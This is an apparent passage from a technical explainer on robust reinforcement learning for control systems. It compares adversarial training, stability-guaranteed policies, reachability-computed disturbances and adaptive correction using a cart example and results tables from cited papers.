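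A designer who anticipates delays can let the attacker cause them during training. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), the attacker chooses at every step whether to delay a simulated lunar lander's action, and by how much, up to 10 steps. Agents trained with a moderately adversarial attacker coped best, while a fully adversarial one made them too conservative. Every method had low returns when delays exceeded four steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) adds that designers have to choose such disturbances carefully to cover realistic delays, and that training then usually needs more data.

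Measuring how much delay a defender tolerates is easier than training it to tolerate delay. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) defines the delay margin as the largest measurement delay at which the system remains stable. To test a particular delay, the experimenter starts the machine near its target, feeds the policy readings delayed by that amount and checks whether the motion dies out. This needs no model of the machine, so a designer could do it for any trained defender.

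### The price of a larger set

Giving the attacker a larger set of disturbances would close some gaps, but at a cost when there is no attack. For linear systems, Lee and colleagues show what sets the size of this cost. On the cart with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, their formula for the extra cost per step becomes

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{(1+P_\star)\,(k-k_\star)^2}{1-(1-k)^2}, \qquad k_\star = 0.618, \quad P_\star = 1.618,$$

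where $k_\star$ is the best gain without an attacker and $P_\star$ the average cost per step at that gain when $\sigma^2 = 1$. The extra cost grows with the square of the change in the gain. When the penalty on the attacker is large, this change is itself about $0.45/(g^2-1)$. Squaring it explains why the extra cost shrinks with the fourth power of $g$ (Lee and colleagues' $\gamma$).

For larger systems, they prove an upper and a lower bound on the extra cost, both proportional to the noise variance. The upper bound is higher when the machine's commands have little influence on some part of its state, and the lower bound is higher when disturbances can still move the machine a long way under the ordinary controller.

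Their example is a system whose position changes by $\rho$ times its velocity at each step, while the controller can change only the velocity. Moving the position by one unit in one step takes a velocity of 3.3 if $\rho = 0.3$, but 0.83 if $\rho = 1.2$. As they raised $\rho$ from 0.3 to 1.2, the difference in cost between the robust and the ordinary controller shrank steadily. A designer can calculate such properties before training and use them to decide how much robustness to require.

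Giving up some performance for robustness to an attacker can also protect against disturbances that no attacker produced. In a linear model of a Boeing 747's flight, the controller designed for noise alone performed best under plain noise, and the adversarially robust controller came close. When the noise's average drifted slowly up and down, the robust controller outperformed the three alternatives. These proofs and simulations assume that the controller always sees the true state, so they don't show how much performance a controller loses by being robust to forces when its readings are late or false.

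### Policies that are stable by construction

A designer can restrict the policy to commands that provably work against every disturbance in the set, instead of searching for the worst one. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) does this with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the function always shrinks, the machine must be approaching its target. At each moment, a program computes which commands make the function shrink fast enough under any disturbance in the set. If the neural network outputs some other command, the program replaces it with the nearest one that qualifies.

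Take a cart in continuous time with $\dot{x} = u + w$, where the disturbance is at most half the distance from the mark, $|w| \le 0.5|x|$. The designer wants $x^2$ to shrink at a rate of at least $x^2$. For positive $x$, the worst disturbance is $0.5x$, so the requirement is

$$2x\,(u + 0.5x) \le -x^2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad u \le -x.$$

At $x = 2$, a proposed command of −3 passes unchanged, while −1.5 becomes −2. The network can learn anything within these limits, and the guarantee holds during and after training.

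Donti and colleagues compared such policies with RARL on a cart-pole, a drone moving in a vertical plane, a small power grid and two randomly generated systems. For each finished policy, they generated a new disturbance to do as much harm as possible within the permitted bound. The average costs were as follows.

| System | RARL, normal | RARL, attacked | Guaranteed policy, normal | Guaranteed policy, attacked |
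|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random system 1 | 27 | Unstable | 33 | 2,321 |
| Random system 2 | 147 | Unstable | 80 | 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | 8.3 | 41.2 | 8.4 | 16.3 |
| Drone | 12.2 | 63.1 | 8.3 | 26.5 |
| Small power grid | 0.67 | 2.17 | 0.61 | 8.91 |

RARL failed under the worst disturbance on two of the five systems, though it had done well on both in normal conditions. The policy with a stability guarantee, trained here with PPO, never became unstable. However, the guarantee doesn't cover cost, and RARL had the lower cost under attack on the power grid.

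To get this guarantee, the designer has to know the matrices that describe the machine, a bound on the disturbance and a suitable Lyapunov function. The cart-pole and drone are nonlinear, so Donti and colleagues treated the error of a linear approximation as part of the disturbance. Their bound on this error holds only near the target, and they chose starting states from which the guaranteed policies would never leave that region. A disturbance that the model leaves out could still push the machine out of it.

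A delay violates the assumption entirely. In the example, the disturbance is limited to half the cart's distance from its mark, so it must be zero as the cart passes the mark. But a controller with delayed readings is still reacting to the cart's earlier position at that moment, so the delay is equivalent to a nonzero push, which no bound proportional to the distance can include.

Researchers have since built stability into more flexible policies. *React to Surprises* (2025) describes policies that keep nonlinear machines stable regardless of the data or algorithm used to train them, so a designer can use ordinary training methods. In *Distributed Control of Network Systems*, Cao and Furieri (2025) prove that their policies for networks of machines also tolerate changes in the connections and in the model's parameters.

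*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound on how far a disturbance can push a machine. On the one-dimensional cart, a bound of this kind is

$$|x_t| \;\le\; (1-k)^t\,|x_0| + \frac{\max|w|}{k}.$$

The starting error fades, and the remaining error is proportional to the largest push, whatever its pattern, so no attacker has to find that pattern. The paper's proof for learned policies requires that the disturbance be limited in size, that the policy be close enough to the best one, and that the machine's motion under the policy not change abruptly with the state.

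### Worst cases computed instead of learned

With a model of the machine, a program can calculate the worst disturbance directly. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from failure. It gives each state a value that measures how well the controller can do if the disturbance is always the worst possible. The slope of this value function shows which disturbance is worst in each state, so the search can't get stuck at a weak attack as the attacker on the cart did.

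The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of state variables. With 50 grid points per variable, the calculation needs about 6 million cells for four variables, 16 billion for six, and more than $10^{20}$ for twelve. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances*, put the practical limit at six. Their simulated drone has twelve state variables, so they calculated the disturbances from a simplified model with only its three angles and three rotation speeds. They did this for 21 limits on the disturbance, up to twice the strength of the drone's own controls, and gradually moved training towards the stronger disturbances.

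They then measured how many of a possible 1,000 steps the drone flew before crashing. The table gives averages over 30 flights per test.

| Training | Computed disturbances | Random disturbances | Constant disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed disturbances | 702 | 901 | 677 |
| PPO without disturbances | 287 | 968 | 638 |
| RARL | 253 | 738 | 313 |
| RAP (population of attackers) | 257 | 802 | 675 |

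Flight lengths varied so much that the new method clearly outperformed all three others only in the first column, where the test disturbances came from the same calculation as those in training. Ordinary PPO did about as well under random and constant disturbances. Training on calculated worst cases helped agents withstand disturbances that training against learned attackers had not prepared them for, but it didn't improve robustness in general.

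Hu and colleagues also trained a small wheeled robot to catch another before it reached a target area. They started all seven real games from positions where they had calculated that the pursuer could always win with perfect play. The trained robot caught a computer-controlled opponent in six games but a human-controlled opponent in only four, compared with two for RARL and three for RAP. The calculation guarantees a catch only for the perfect strategy in the model, not for a neural network that has learned to approximate it.

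Newer methods avoid the grid. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) finds harmful disturbances by sampling. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses the fact that for many machines the worst disturbance is always at one of its limits. For each channel, the program tests which direction lowers the estimated value and trains the attacker to push fully in that direction. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) approximates the same value function with adversarial reinforcement learning. During operation, a safety filter can use the value function to switch to a fallback policy when the margin becomes too small.

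These methods can handle larger machines, but a learned value function may be wrong in the states that matter. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) trains its attacker against a wide range of control policies for this reason, but warns that its guarantees "do not automatically extend to learned values and policies." It suggests conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate set of test cases to calculate how likely a prediction is to hold. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and applies only to conditions like those in the test cases.

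*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* uses conformal prediction to set the limit on the attacker's disturbances. The program learns a model of the robot from data and calibrates how far reality may deviate from the model's predictions. An attacker then learns the most harmful sequence of deviations within that limit. The program predicts how each of the robot's possible plans would turn out under this attack and picks the best. The designer no longer has to guess the limit, but a fault unlike anything in the data can still exceed it.

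### Adapting during the run

A fixed policy has to be ready for every disturbance in advance. An adaptive one can instead estimate the disturbance as it happens. On the cart, the program can compare the position it expected with the one it measures. The difference is the last push, so it subtracts this push from its next command:

$$u_t = -kx_t - \hat{w}_t, \qquad \hat{w}_t = x_t - x_{t-1} - u_{t-1}.$$

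Without the correction, a constant push of 1 would leave a cart with $k = 0.618$ at rest 1.62 from its mark. The correction brings it back to the mark, even if nobody listed the cause of the push or trained for it.

But the correction works only if the next push resembles the last one. An attacker can hold a push of −1 until the program has cancelled it, then switch to +1. The correction now adds to the push, and the cart jumps to a distance of 2, further than any push within the limit could move it without adaptation. A delay is even worse, because the program treats the delayed effects of its own commands as outside pushes and tries to cancel them, so the swing grows by about 35 percent per step. The plain defender with the same gain brings the delayed cart to rest.

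Real adaptive methods are more sophisticated, but they also need assumptions. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) notes that classical adaptive control requires a known model structure and motion varied enough to reveal the unknown quantities. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) estimates the disturbance as a combination of simple functions. It trains the policy on many random combinations, then updates the combination in flight. The paper criticises methods with fixed functions because they can't learn disturbances those functions can't express.

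Adaptation also takes time. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), a flying robot learns a correction to its simulator from recent flight data and retrains its policy in the corrected simulator. It compensated for a large error in the model after two updates, or ten seconds of flight. That is fast enough to adapt to a heavier payload, but too slow for Xu and Tran's cart, which failed in about two seconds.

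Detecting a fault can be faster than learning to handle it, if the designer has prepared a response. A monitor that recognised the one-step delay on the cart could lower the gain to 0.25, which would roughly halve the deviation at each step. But it would have to identify the fault as a delay, because under a constant push the lower gain would let the cart drift four units from its mark. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) aims to recover from faults absent from training by adding corrections to a fixed policy. It presents this as a complement to robust training, which often works poorly under unexpected faults and has no way to recover from them.

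*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation* also leaves the trained policy unchanged and limits the size of the correction. On the cart, a limit of 0.3 reduces the distance from the mark from 1.62 to 1.13 under a constant push of 1, and from 2 to 1.3 under the worst sequence of pushes, so the cart stays on the track. With a one-step delay, the correction may still keep the cart swinging, but the swing can no longer grow without limit because the underlying defender tolerates the delay. The gain learned against the harshest attacker, $k = 1$, would be a poor base for such a correction because the defender would not tolerate the delay at that gain.
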